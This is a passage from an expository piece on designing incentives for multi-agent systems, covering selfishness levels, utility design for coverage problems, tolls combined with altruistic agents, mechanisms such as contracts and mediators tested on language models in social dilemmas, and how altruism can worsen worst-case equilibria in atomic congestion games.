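The estimated λ was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok. None of the four was statistically distinguishable from pure self-interest. A negative λ would have fit GPT-5.4 Mini's choices better, meaning it played more competitively than a selfish agent would, but the method did not allow negative values. GPT-4o was the exception, with an estimated λ of at least 4.1, which corresponds to an altruism level of at least 0.8. Its choices were the least consistent, so the upper end of its λ is hard to estimate.

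These numbers come from one kind of prompt. In the example, the model advises one side in a high-stakes decision, and an adviser may reasonably put its client first. The same models cooperated much more after reaching an agreement, so a λ of zero does not predict what they will do in other settings.

If most models do need an intervention, developers might not have to apply it to every agent. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between teams, one aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. However, Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can make a group of prosocial agents collapse.

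### How much prosociality is enough?

The software example needed λ = 2. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, provide a general way to calculate such thresholds. They define a game's *selfishness level* as the smallest λ at which some best outcome becomes an equilibrium. The λ needed to sustain a given best outcome is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the group's loss, across all changes from that outcome that would benefit the agent making them. If several outcomes tie for best, the selfishness level is the lowest λ that works for any of them.

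Slacking in the example raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the group's by 1, so the ratio is 2. A larger private gain does not always require a larger λ to prevent. In the same game before any contract, defecting against a hard-working partner raises an agent's payoff by 6 but lowers the group's by 12, so λ = 1/2 is enough to prevent it.

Group size can push the threshold either way. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, let cooperation cost an agent c and give b to each of the others. A defector saves c, while the group loses b(n − 1) − c, so the selfishness level is

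c / (b(n − 1) − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1/2 for two agents and about 0.03 for eleven. Each defection hurts more people in a larger group, so less concern for the total is enough to make an agent cooperate.

In a public goods game, agents contribute to a common pot, which grows by a factor m and is then split equally. Withholding one unit gains an agent 1 − m/n and costs the group m − 1, so the selfishness level is

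(1 − m/n) / (m − 1)

For m = 1.6, this is 1.13 with five agents. It rises toward 1.67 as the group grows, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in.

Apt and Schäfer prove that every congestion game with finitely many agents and choices has a finite selfishness level, so some λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium, though worse equilibria may also exist. But they find that no finite λ is enough for the tragedy of the commons, in which agents choose how much of a shared resource to use. Near the best outcome, taking slightly more brings a clear private gain and almost no loss to the group, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit.

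Moderate concern for others can remove most of the waste even when the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose ten agents share a resource, and each unit they take is worth 1 minus the total amount taken. Selfish agents achieve 33% of the best possible welfare. With λ = 1 they achieve 92%, though exact optimality would need an infinite λ. Moderate concern also removes most of the waste on Pigou's roads.

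### A threshold for shared capacity

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, derive a threshold for agents that share a fixed capacity, such as a limit on requests. Each of n agents chooses a demand x. If total demand X exceeds the capacity C, the excess reduces everybody's reward. Agent i receives

xᵢ − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

where β, which is greater than 1, measures how much damage each unit of overload does to the group.

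Once the system is overloaded, one more unit of demand brings the agent a benefit of 1 and a loss of β/n. If β is less than n, a selfish agent still gains overall, so it asks for as much as it can. But the extra unit changes the group's total welfare by 1 − β, which is a loss.

Mumcu and Yilmaz's agents give a share 1 − λ of their weight to their own reward and a share λ to the group's average reward. This λ therefore runs only from 0 to 1. An agent stops adding to the overload when

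(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0

Multiplying by n and simplifying gives n − β − λ(n − 1) ≤ 0. The threshold is therefore

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1)

With five agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is 3.4/4 = 0.85. Agents below it keep increasing their demand even when the system is overloaded, while agents above it have no reason to exceed capacity. The change is abrupt because each extra unit of demand does the same damage. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, traffic improves gradually as drivers become more altruistic.

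If β stays fixed while n grows, λ* approaches 1, mostly because of how λ is scaled. Average welfare divides the total by n, so in a large group an agent needs a λ close to 1 just to give the other agents a moderate weight. A λ* near 1 therefore doesn't mean that agents must be almost completely selfless. The table converts the threshold for β = 1.6 to the other measures of prosociality.

| Agents | λ* as a share, on average welfare | Weight on total welfare, added to own reward | Altruism level α |
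|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 1.66 | 0.62 |

The third column matches Apt and Schäfer's result for the public goods game with m = 1.6, because the private gain and the group's loss are the same in both. The required concern for the total levels off.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that an overload does the same total damage however many agents share the system. If each excess unit instead harms every agent as much as it did in the group of five, β grows with n. With 50 agents, β is then 16 and λ* is only 0.69.

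A toll could produce the same change in behavior. With five agents and β = 1.6, an extra unit during overload is worth 0.68 to the agent that requests it and harms the other four by a total of 1.28. A toll of at least 0.68 removes the incentive to request it. This minimum is 53% of the harm to the others, the same fraction as the altruism level in the table, so neither full altruism nor the full marginal-cost toll is necessary.

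Mumcu and Yilmaz simulated five agents with a capacity of 20 over episodes of 20 steps, using five small language models in turn. They raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For every model, overload was frequent at low λ and fell most sharply near 0.85, though the fall was gradual for some models and sudden for others. They also tested Phi-3.5-mini with β = 3, for which the predicted threshold is 0.5. The system was persistently overloaded when λ was below 0.5 and stable at 0.5 and above.

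This is weaker evidence about language models than it may appear. The models only proposed possible demands, and the simulation used a formula that already contained λ to choose among them. The formula scored self-interest by the size of the demand, without subtracting the agent's share of the overload penalty, and divided that score by the largest demand allowed. Its tipping point therefore depends on a limit that does not appear in the theorem, so the close match to 0.85 partly reflects how the scores were scaled. Every run had five agents, so the simulation doesn't test how the threshold changes as the group grows.

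## The case for designing every agent's objective when one owner controls them all

Tolls and prosociality both correct an objective that an agent already has. When one company builds and runs every agent, such as a fleet of survey drones, its engineers set the objective from the start. They can make the drones selfish, altruistic or neither, choosing whichever objective leads to the best equilibrium. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, distinguishes these programmable agents from agents whose self-interest a designer has to accept.

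A central computer could also assign every drone to a site, but collecting the necessary information may be impractical, and the system would stop if that computer failed. The engineers therefore let each drone decide for itself. They define a *system objective*, W, which measures how well the whole fleet is doing, and then give each drone a *local utility* based on what it can observe, such as the value of the sites within reach and the number of other drones there. Choosing these utilities is called *utility design*.

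The agents also need a learning rule that leads them to an equilibrium. Under the simplest rule, they take turns switching to whichever option currently gives them the most utility. If utility depends only on how many agents share each resource, the agents are playing a congestion game, and this process always reaches an equilibrium.

### Two cameras and three sites

Suppose site A is worth 10, site B 9 and site C 1. Camera 1 can watch A or B, and camera 2 can watch A or C. A second camera on the same site adds nothing. The best plan puts camera 1 on B and camera 2 on A, for a total of 19.

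Under *marginal contribution*, each camera's utility is what it adds to the total, which is the site's full value if the camera is alone there and zero if it isn't. Under *equal shares*, cameras on the same site split its value equally. The *Shapley value* is the average of what an agent adds across every order in which the agents could arrive. If both cameras watch A, the first to arrive adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 5, the same as under equal shares here.

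| Camera 1, camera 2 | Total | Utilities under marginal contribution | Utilities under equal or Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 11 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| A, A | 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| B, A | 19 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| B, C | 10 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |

With marginal contribution, the cameras can get stuck in the first row, because camera 1 would lose 1 by moving to B and camera 2 would lose 1 by moving to A. The total in that row is 58% of the best possible. With equal shares, the cameras reach the best plan from any starting point. From the first row, camera 2 leaves C for half of A, which prompts camera 1 to move to B.

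If both cameras are fully altruistic and maximise the total, they also get stuck in the first row, because either move alone would reduce the total from 11 to 10. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, note that giving every agent the system objective guarantees only half of the best value in such problems. Equal shares succeed here because they give camera 2 a reason to make a move that lowers the total at first.

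Shapley shares and equal shares differ when the agents are not identical. Suppose two cameras watch a site worth 1. One detects 90% of intruders and the other 50%, and their detections are independent, so together they detect 95%. Equal shares give each camera 0.475. Marginal contribution gives the better camera 0.45 and the other 0.05, while Shapley shares give them 0.675 and 0.275.

Shapley shares always add up to the value produced, but the number of possible arrival orders grows very quickly with the number of agents. Wierman, in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, warns that computing the shares can be prohibitive in large systems. Shapley shares are hard to avoid if local utilities must add up to the total and guarantee an equilibrium. But an owner doesn't need the utilities to add up, because utilities inside software are not payments.

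### Finding the worst case with a linear program

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) gives a method for computing what any such rule guarantees. A resource of value v produces v · w(j) when j agents use it, and each of them gets utility v · f(j). The designer knows w and chooses f, but doesn't know which resources will exist or what options each agent will have. In the camera problem, w(j) is always 1 for a watched site. Marginal contribution sets f(1) to 1 and f(j) to 0 for larger j, while equal shares set f(j) to 1/j.

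The price of anarchy is now a ratio of values rather than costs, so it is at most 1, and higher is better.

Infinitely many games fit this description, but most of their details don't affect the ratio. Deleting all of an agent's options except the two it uses in the worst equilibrium and the best plan leaves the ratio unchanged. So does rescaling the resources' values so that the equilibrium is worth 1. Then all that matters about each resource is its value and three counts: the number of agents that use it only in the equilibrium (a), only in the best plan (b), and in both (x).

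Let θ(a, x, b) be the combined value of all resources with those counts. The worst game is the one that maximises the value of the best plan,

Σ w(b + x) · θ(a, x, b)

subject to θ never being negative, the equilibrium being worth Σ w(a + x) · θ(a, x, b) = 1, and

Σ [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] · θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0

The last condition is that agents don't gain, in total, when each switches alone to its place in the best plan. Each of the a agents would give up f(a + x) per unit of value, and each of the b agents would gain f(a + x + 1). Equilibrium requires that no individual agent gains, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that using the sum gives the same answer. The problem is now a linear program, which standard software can solve, and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by its maximum.

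To find the best rule, they use the program's dual, a matching minimisation problem with the same solution value. The values of f can now be unknowns too. The computer looks for the smallest μ, and the f that achieves it, such that

w(b + x) − μ · w(a + x) + a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0

for every relevant combination of counts. The guarantee is then 1/μ. For ten agents, there are 11 unknowns and about 200 constraints. A version for costs instead of values can find optimal local tolls.

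### What the best rules guarantee

In coverage problems like the one with the cameras, the calculation reduces to a short formula. If f(1) = 1 and f never rises as more agents share a resource, n agents are guaranteed at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best value. Here χ is the largest of (n − 1) · f(n) and the values of j · f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to n − 1.

With two agents, χ is the larger of 1 − f(2) and f(2). If f(2) is too low, agents avoid a valuable site even when another agent could easily leave it. If f(2) is too high, they crowd together. The best compromise is f(2) = 1/2, which guarantees 2/3. The formula gives these guarantees for larger groups:

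| Largest number of agents | Marginal contribution | Equal or Shapley shares | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

For ten agents, the best rule gives each agent 0.418 of a site's value when two share it, 0.254 when three do and 0.180 when four do. Two agents on the same site therefore get only 0.836 of its value between them, and the rest goes to nobody. Paccagnan and colleagues show that this rule would not have been found using smoothness, a standard technique for proving such guarantees. Smoothness favors equal shares and can't be used to prove a guarantee above 1/2 for any rule in coverage problems.

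The best rule above is compatible with *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), which shows that any rule guaranteeing an equilibrium in every game of this type is equivalent to a generalised form of Shapley shares. The best rule amounts to splitting a site's value equally among the agents there, with the site treated as worth 0.836 when two agents share it.

The limiting figure of 0.632 is 1 − 1/e. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that no fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more in coverage problems, unless P = NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). In terms of this guarantee, the owner loses nothing by letting the agents decide for themselves. But the agents may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium in some problems, though the number of rounds is known to be manageable in simpler cases, such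 as when each agent picks a single resource.

The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) extends these results to *submodular* problems, in which each extra agent adds no more value than the one before. In tests with up to 20 agents, where j agents using the same resource produced a value of jᵈ, splitting that value equally among them guaranteed nearly as much total value as the best rule when d was at least 0.5. As d approached zero, the guarantee for equal shares fell to about half of the optimal total.

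They also test the rules on assigning vehicles to targets. Each vehicle that attacks a target succeeds with probability p, so at least one of j vehicles succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. The test used 10 vehicles, 11 targets of random value and p = 0.8. Each vehicle could choose between two randomly selected targets. The table compares the guarantees with the worst equilibria found in 100,000 random problems.

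| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best value | Worst share found |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal shares | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

Although the best rule was designed for the worst case, it also produced fewer poor outcomes across the random problems. But its lead over equal shares in the worst problem found was only about half as large as its lead in the guarantees.

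In a second test, 100 network nodes chose which of 1,000 data items to store. The best rule again beat equal shares, both on average and in the worst runs. Paccagnan and Marden report the speed for one setting, where the nodes settled within 11 rounds.

Utility design helps much less when agents are worth more together than apart. If ten agents on one shared site would produce 100 times as much as a single agent, they might still spread out over ten sites and produce only 10 times as much as one agent, because the first to move to the empty shared site would gain nothing under any rule. No rule can guarantee more than 10% of the best value in this case.

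### Agents that learn how to mix their rewards

The linear program requires a known formula for the value of each resource. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for agents that must learn in an unfamiliar environment. Each agent starts with almost all the weight on its own loss (the quantity it tries to minimise) and gradually learns how much of that loss to share with the others.

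With three agents, for example, agent 1 might minimise

0.9 · own loss + 0.3 · agent 2's loss + 0.5 · agent 3's loss

Agent 2 chose the 0.3 and agent 3 chose the 0.5, so each agent decides how much weight the others must give its losses. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so mixing leaves the group's total loss unchanged. An agent keeps its current shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy that agents can estimate as they learn.

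In one test, four simulated drivers each took 65 minutes until a new shortcut led them all to use the same roads, which raised each trip to 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone slower. When the drivers used D3C, the average fell back to almost 65 minutes. In a game where two agents could take each other's coins, agents using D3C scored close to the fully cooperative level, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while.

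D3C also outperformed selfish learning in a five-agent version of Cleanup, the game where someone has to clear waste before apples can grow. Agents trained only on the group's total reward always split into three who ate and two who cleaned. The D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned some reward.

These results show that agents can learn a useful compromise without a central planner, but they lack a guarantee like those for coverage. The bound applies only near the agents' current behavior, and the agents must share their rewards honestly. Gemp and colleagues treat full sharing as the ideal, which is right if the total has only one local optimum. In the camera problem it has two, so full altruists could get stuck at the worse one.

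### What a better worst case costs

If B is now worth 3 and C is worth 4 in the camera example, the best plan puts camera 1 on A and camera 2 on C, for a total of 14. Under equal shares, half of A is worth more than all of B or all of C, so the only equilibrium has both cameras watching A, for a total of 10. Under marginal contribution, the best plan is an equilibrium, and the only other equilibrium has a total of 13.

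Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for coverage rules that use only local information and never give an agent more when others join it. The marginal contribution rule always makes the best plan an equilibrium, so its price of stability is 1. Any rule that guarantees more than half of the best plan's value in the worst case has a price of stability below 1. At the highest possible guarantee, 0.632, the price of stability is also 0.632.

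Giving agents more information can remove the trade-off. In a design by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each agent compares the most valuable uncovered site it can reach with those that certain other agents can reach. It uses the comparison to switch between marginal contribution and the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. The combined rule guarantees at least 0.632 of the best plan's value and still makes that plan an equilibrium.

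The guarantees also apply only after the agents settle. *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that start with no sites and take turns choosing. When agents are rewarded by marginal contribution, they reach at least half of the best possible value after one round, and later moves never reduce the total. But under a rule that achieves the best guarantee at equilibrium, the value after one round can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible when there are many agents.

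More rounds don't fully solve this. Suppose sites P and Q are worth 1 each, R is worth 1/2, and the agents use equal shares. Agent 1 can choose P or Q and picks P. Agent 2 can choose P or R and would get 1/2 from either. It might stay on R for many rounds and then join agent 1 on P just before the rounds end, leaving a total of 1 when 2 was possible. Konda and colleagues use this kind of tie to show that no rule can guarantee more than half after a fixed number of rounds. If sites change faster than the agents settle, marginal contribution may therefore be the safer choice.

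### Agents the owner cannot see or control

The coverage guarantees above assume that agents can see who else is using a site. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends the linear program to agents with limited information. If even one agent can't see another's choices, no rule can guarantee more than half in coverage problems. Marginal contribution still guarantees half as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other. But if three of ten agents can see nobody else and the other seven can see everyone, the best possible guarantee drops to a quarter.

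The loss can be smaller when a second agent at a site still adds value. In Singh and Brown's calculations with w(j) = j^0.75, the guarantee stayed above half even when no agent could see any other. Rules designed for full information also remained close to the best available when some agents could no longer see the others.

A more basic problem is that an owner can't choose the utilities of outsiders who use the same resources, and independent contributors may refuse to take part. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) consider a platform with a fixed budget that doesn't know each contributor's cost of taking part. Paying people in proportion to their marginal contributions always leads to an equilibrium if each person's cost is below the budget. If each cost is a tiny fraction of the budget, every equilibrium achieves at least about half of the best value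 achievable within the budget. No fixed payment rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half.

This platform can lack a stable outcome under Shapley payments, because someone always wants to join or leave. An owner who programs every agent avoids this problem, since the agents have no private costs and cannot opt out.

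## The case for combining tolls with prosocial agents

A company that lets outside agents work on its servers can count their requests and charge more at busy times, but it may have no way to tell whether an agent checked its work before handing it over. Supporters of a combined approach would use rules and charges for observable conduct and rely on the agents' own motives for the rest. Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this view, because contracts and prosociality complemented each other when a contract could not cover everything.

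But an altruistic agent that also pays a toll for the same harm may count that harm twice.

### Counting the same harm twice

On Pigou's two roads, full altruists already reach the best split without a toll, because they compare 2x on the short road with 1 on the long one. Now suppose the operator also charges the full marginal-cost toll of x. Drivers who add the toll to everything they already count will compare 3x with 1, and only a third of them will take the short road. The total delay is

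1 − 1/3 + (1/3)² = 7/9

instead of 3/4. The short road now has too little traffic. The total is the same as for half-altruistic drivers who pay no toll, and who err equally far in the other direction.

A toll fixed in advance overcorrects more than a marginal-cost toll, because the marginal-cost toll falls as the road empties. For selfish drivers, the right fixed toll is 1/2. Full altruists who pay it compare 2x + 1/2 with 1, so only a quarter of them take the short road and the total rises to 13/16.

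The effects of altruism and tolls can stack because both add a term of the same form to a driver's cost, as *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing* (2022) points out.

### A toll adjusted for altruism

A driver with altruism level α who adds the toll in full sees a cost of ℓ(x) + α · x · ℓ′(x) + toll. For the best traffic pattern, this should equal ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x). The correct toll is therefore

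(1 − α) · x · ℓ′(x)

Selfish drivers pay the whole marginal-cost toll, drivers with α = 1/4 pay three quarters of it, and full altruists pay nothing.

To set any marginal-cost toll, the designer needs to know the traffic, the slope of the delay curve and the drivers' toll sensitivity. This version also requires α. On Pigou's roads, it is safer to underestimate altruism than to overestimate it. If the designer mistakes full altruists for selfish drivers and charges them the full toll, total delay is 1/36 above the optimum. If the designer mistakes selfish drivers for full altruists and charges nothing, it is 1/4 above, a loss nine times as large.

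*Kantians Defy the Economists' Mantra of Uniform Pigovian Emissions Taxes* (Eichner and Pethig, 2020) derives the same formula for pollution. In the model, people decide how much of a polluting good to consume. A moral person gives a weight κ to the damage that would follow if everybody consumed as much as that person does. If everyone has the same κ, the best tax is (1 − κ) times the marginal damage.

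If people differ in their degree of morality, κ, each type needs a different tax rate, at least when the government measures welfare by actual consumption and damage. Charging everyone the full tax would cut pollution below the efficient level. The best single rate depends on average morality, and it works less well when morality varies more.

Routing can leave more room for error, because it doesn't matter which drivers take which road. Suppose half of the drivers on Pigou's roads are selfish and half are fully altruistic. With any fixed toll between 0 and 1/2, the selfish drivers take the short road and the altruists take the long one, which is the best split.

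### Should an altruist count the toll as a cost?

Daube and Ulph (2014), in *Moral Behaviour, Altruism and Environmental Policy*, study a similar polluting good and conclude the opposite, that the full tax is right however moral people are. Their moral consumers also ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but they recognize that the government would then refund each person exactly what that person had paid. The refund cancels the tax in the moral part of their decision, so the tax affects only the selfish part. Eichner and Pethig's consumers instead treat the refund as fixed and count the tax in full.

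The same distinction applies to roads. Suppose an agent includes the toll in its own cost but leaves it out of the social cost, because somebody else receives the money. Its perceived cost is

(1 − α) · [ℓ(x) + toll] + α · [ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)]

With the full marginal-cost toll, the cost each agent perceives equals ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x) for every level of altruism α. The operator can then charge everyone the same toll without knowing how altruistic anyone is, and the toll does not overcorrect.

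This version also divides the work between the toll and the agent as the combined view intends. If the toll covers only a share φ of the harm, because the rest leaves no record, the agent counts φ of the harm through the toll and a fraction α of the rest on its own. When φ and α are both 1/2, the agent counts three quarters of the harm, which removes 98% of the avoidable delay on Pigou's roads. The toll or the agent's own concern for others would remove 89% alone. An engineer who writes an agent's objective can build it this way, but an operator who charges other people's agents can't be sure that they treat the toll like this.

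Daube and Ulph also show that caring about others may not be enough to change behavior. Someone who believes that their own emissions leave the total unchanged will consume as much as before, however altruistic they are, unless they follow the moral rule. An engineer building routing software can avoid this problem by giving the agent the formula for the harm per unit of traffic.

### Mechanisms for models told to be selfish

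Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how much rules can achieve without prosocial motives. They told six language models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma (where two sellers gain by undercutting each other) and a Trust Game (where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns).

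They then added four kinds of mechanism. Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see recent moves. Under *reputation*, partners change every round, but players can see how a new partner behaved before.

The third mechanism is a *mediator*, which can move on a player's behalf according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for the one who delegates if only one does. If one player delegates, the other therefore gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting, and a player who delegates never gets 0.

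The fourth is a *contract* that moves points between players depending on what they do. If a defector must give the other player 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. This works like a toll paid directly to the player harmed. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

The table shows what each model earned on average when matched with all the others. Zero is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

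| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
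| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best for four of the models, mediators for Claude and repetition for GPT-4o. Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and in the public goods game it earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best move but then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

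Contracts led mostly because of the public goods game, where they achieved 88% of the possible gain, compared with 47% for mediators and 33% for repetition. In the trust game, repetition did better than both contracts and mediators. Reputation did worst overall, and showing the models more of the history, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered its average from 0.32 to 0.23.

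Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain cooperation among selfish players if they know enough about the past and further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. They also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism.

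These results support leaving visible conduct to rules, since capable agents cooperated without being told to care about one another. They also suggest that prosocial motives are fragile without rules. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, and it earned the least and almost disappeared from the simulated population. However, the experiment doesn't test whether prosocial motives can guide conduct that rules miss, because every action was visible to the mechanism and no model was told to be prosocial.

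### Payments that nobody has to make

A mediator can sometimes change behavior with a promise alone. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) considers two owners who each choose whether their negotiating agents will use free-form language or structured messages. If both choose language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2.

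The mediator promises the first owner a bonus of 6 for choosing language when the second chooses structured messages. Language then earns the first owner 4 instead of −2 in that case, more than the 3 from structured messages. Language was already the first owner's better choice if the second owner picked language. The second owner can predict this and picks language too, so the mediator never pays the bonus.

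Altruism would not have solved this problem. Both matching outcomes total 8, so two owners who cared only about the total would still have to guess which format the other would choose. The example supports using rules for coordination even when everyone's motives are good.

The promise has to be credible, and the mediator must be able to see which format each owner chose. Madmon and Tennenholtz think payments are practical on platforms that already meter and bill for their services, but often impractical in open-source or decentralised systems, where nobody has the authority to enforce them.

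### The smallest reward transfer that resolves a dilemma

Agents can also give one another a reason to cooperate by sharing their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest transfers that make cooperation each player's best choice whatever the others do. Each player commits before the game to hand over a fixed proportion of its future rewards. D3C's agents learn the same kind of reward sharing by trial and error.

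In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps a share s of their rewards and gives the rest to the other, defecting is worth s to a player and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s). These are equal at s = 3/4, so each player needs to give away only slightly more than a quarter to make cooperating the better choice. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still ends up with 3.

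Larger groups can make this harder. If the benefit of 3 is spread evenly over all the other players, each of n players can keep at most

3 / (3 + n − 1)

which is 3/5 for three players, 1/4 for ten and less than 3% for a hundred. But if each player's cooperation helps only one neighbor, everyone can keep 3/4 in a group of any size by sharing only with the player whose action affects them. In between, if everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance, the share that players can keep never falls below 3/7.

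An altruism level of 1/3 would be enough in all of these games, however large the group. Defecting gains the agent 1 and lowers the group's total payoff by 2, so an agent with α = 1/3 is indifferent between defecting and cooperating. This suggests using transfers where each agent affects a few identifiable others, and built-in motives where each agent has a small effect on many others.

Reward transfers also blur the line between what rules can and can't cover, because they depend on results and nobody has to observe the actions. In the earlier software example, where effort is hidden, slacking beside a hard-working partner raises an agent's payoff from 10 to 12 and cuts the partner's to 7. An agent that keeps a share s of its own earnings and receives 1 − s of its partner's would get

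12s + 7(1 − s) = 7 + 5s

by slacking, which is less than 10 if s is below 3/5. Working hard is already the better choice if the partner slacks. If both agents hand over slightly more than 40% of their earnings, they will therefore both work hard, even if they are selfish and nobody can see their effort.

Huang and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that payments can't depend on anything that reveals effort, as earnings would. How realistic that is depends on the task. Two firms that sell a product together may be able to measure and share the profits. But if careless code fails years later, or harms people outside the agreement, sharing profits won't give the agents a reason to prevent it, so motives matter most for this kind of harm.

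Transfers also require a binding agreement and a currency that all players value equally. Some players may still refuse to sign. In the game of Chicken, for example, a player who expects the other to back down can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement. Finding the smallest transfers is slow for large groups with no simple structure. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues' program took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player.

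## Why equal altruism in every agent can worsen the worst outcome

On Pigou's two roads, total delay fell steadily as every driver became more altruistic. In atomic games, which have a finite number of agents, equal altruism still improves the best equilibrium but can make the worst one worse.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, proved this for games in which each road's delay rises linearly with the number of users. If every agent has altruism level α, the price of anarchy is

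(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

It is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 for agents with α = 1/2 and 3 for full altruists.

### A move that helps only if others move too

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two drivers in which the total delay of the worst equilibrium rises from 2 to 6 hours. The drivers start in different places and have the same destination, and each road's delay in hours equals the number of drivers on it. A layout that produces these totals gives each driver a direct road to the destination and a detour, which follows two link roads to the other driver's starting point and then the other driver's direct road.

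If both drivers go direct, each travels for 1 hour and the total is 2 hours. If both take the detour, each drives alone along three roads and the total is 6 hours.

Selfish drivers would not stay on the detours. A driver who switched back to the direct road would share it with the other driver, whose detour ends on that road, but would arrive after 2 hours instead of 3. The other driver would then gain even more by switching, so both would end up on the direct roads.

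A full altruist also counts what the first of these moves does to the other driver, whose journey would lengthen from 3 hours to 4. The total would still be 6, so the altruist has no reason to move. The example doesn't depend on this tie, because if the direct roads were 1% slower, the move would raise the total from 6.02 to 6.04 and the altruist would refuse it. Two moves together would cut the total to about 2, but neither driver can make both.

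Partial altruists would not get stuck in the bad outcome in the original version, because they value an hour of their own time more than an hour of somebody else's. But they can get stuck in a bad outcome on other networks. For every level of altruism, Chen and colleagues construct such a network with three agents and six roads. For α = 1/2, three roads have a delay of 1.5x and the other three a delay of x.

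Each agent has a short route made up of one road of each kind, and no two short routes share a road. If all three agents take their short routes, each travels for 2.5 hours. Each agent also has a long route made up of three roads from the others' short routes. If all three take their long routes, two agents share each of the slower roads, and everyone travels for 7 hours, which is 2.8 times as long.

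If one agent alone returned to its short route, it would save half an hour and delay the other two by a total of one hour. With α = 1/2, it weighs their time half as much as its own, so the saving and the delay cancel out and it stays where it is, whereas a selfish agent would switch.

### Why the ratio cannot be higher

To prove that no linear game does worse, Chen and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the best plan, one road at a time. They first show that it is enough to consider roads whose delay equals the number of agents using them. Suppose that x agents use a road at equilibrium and y agents use it in the best plan.

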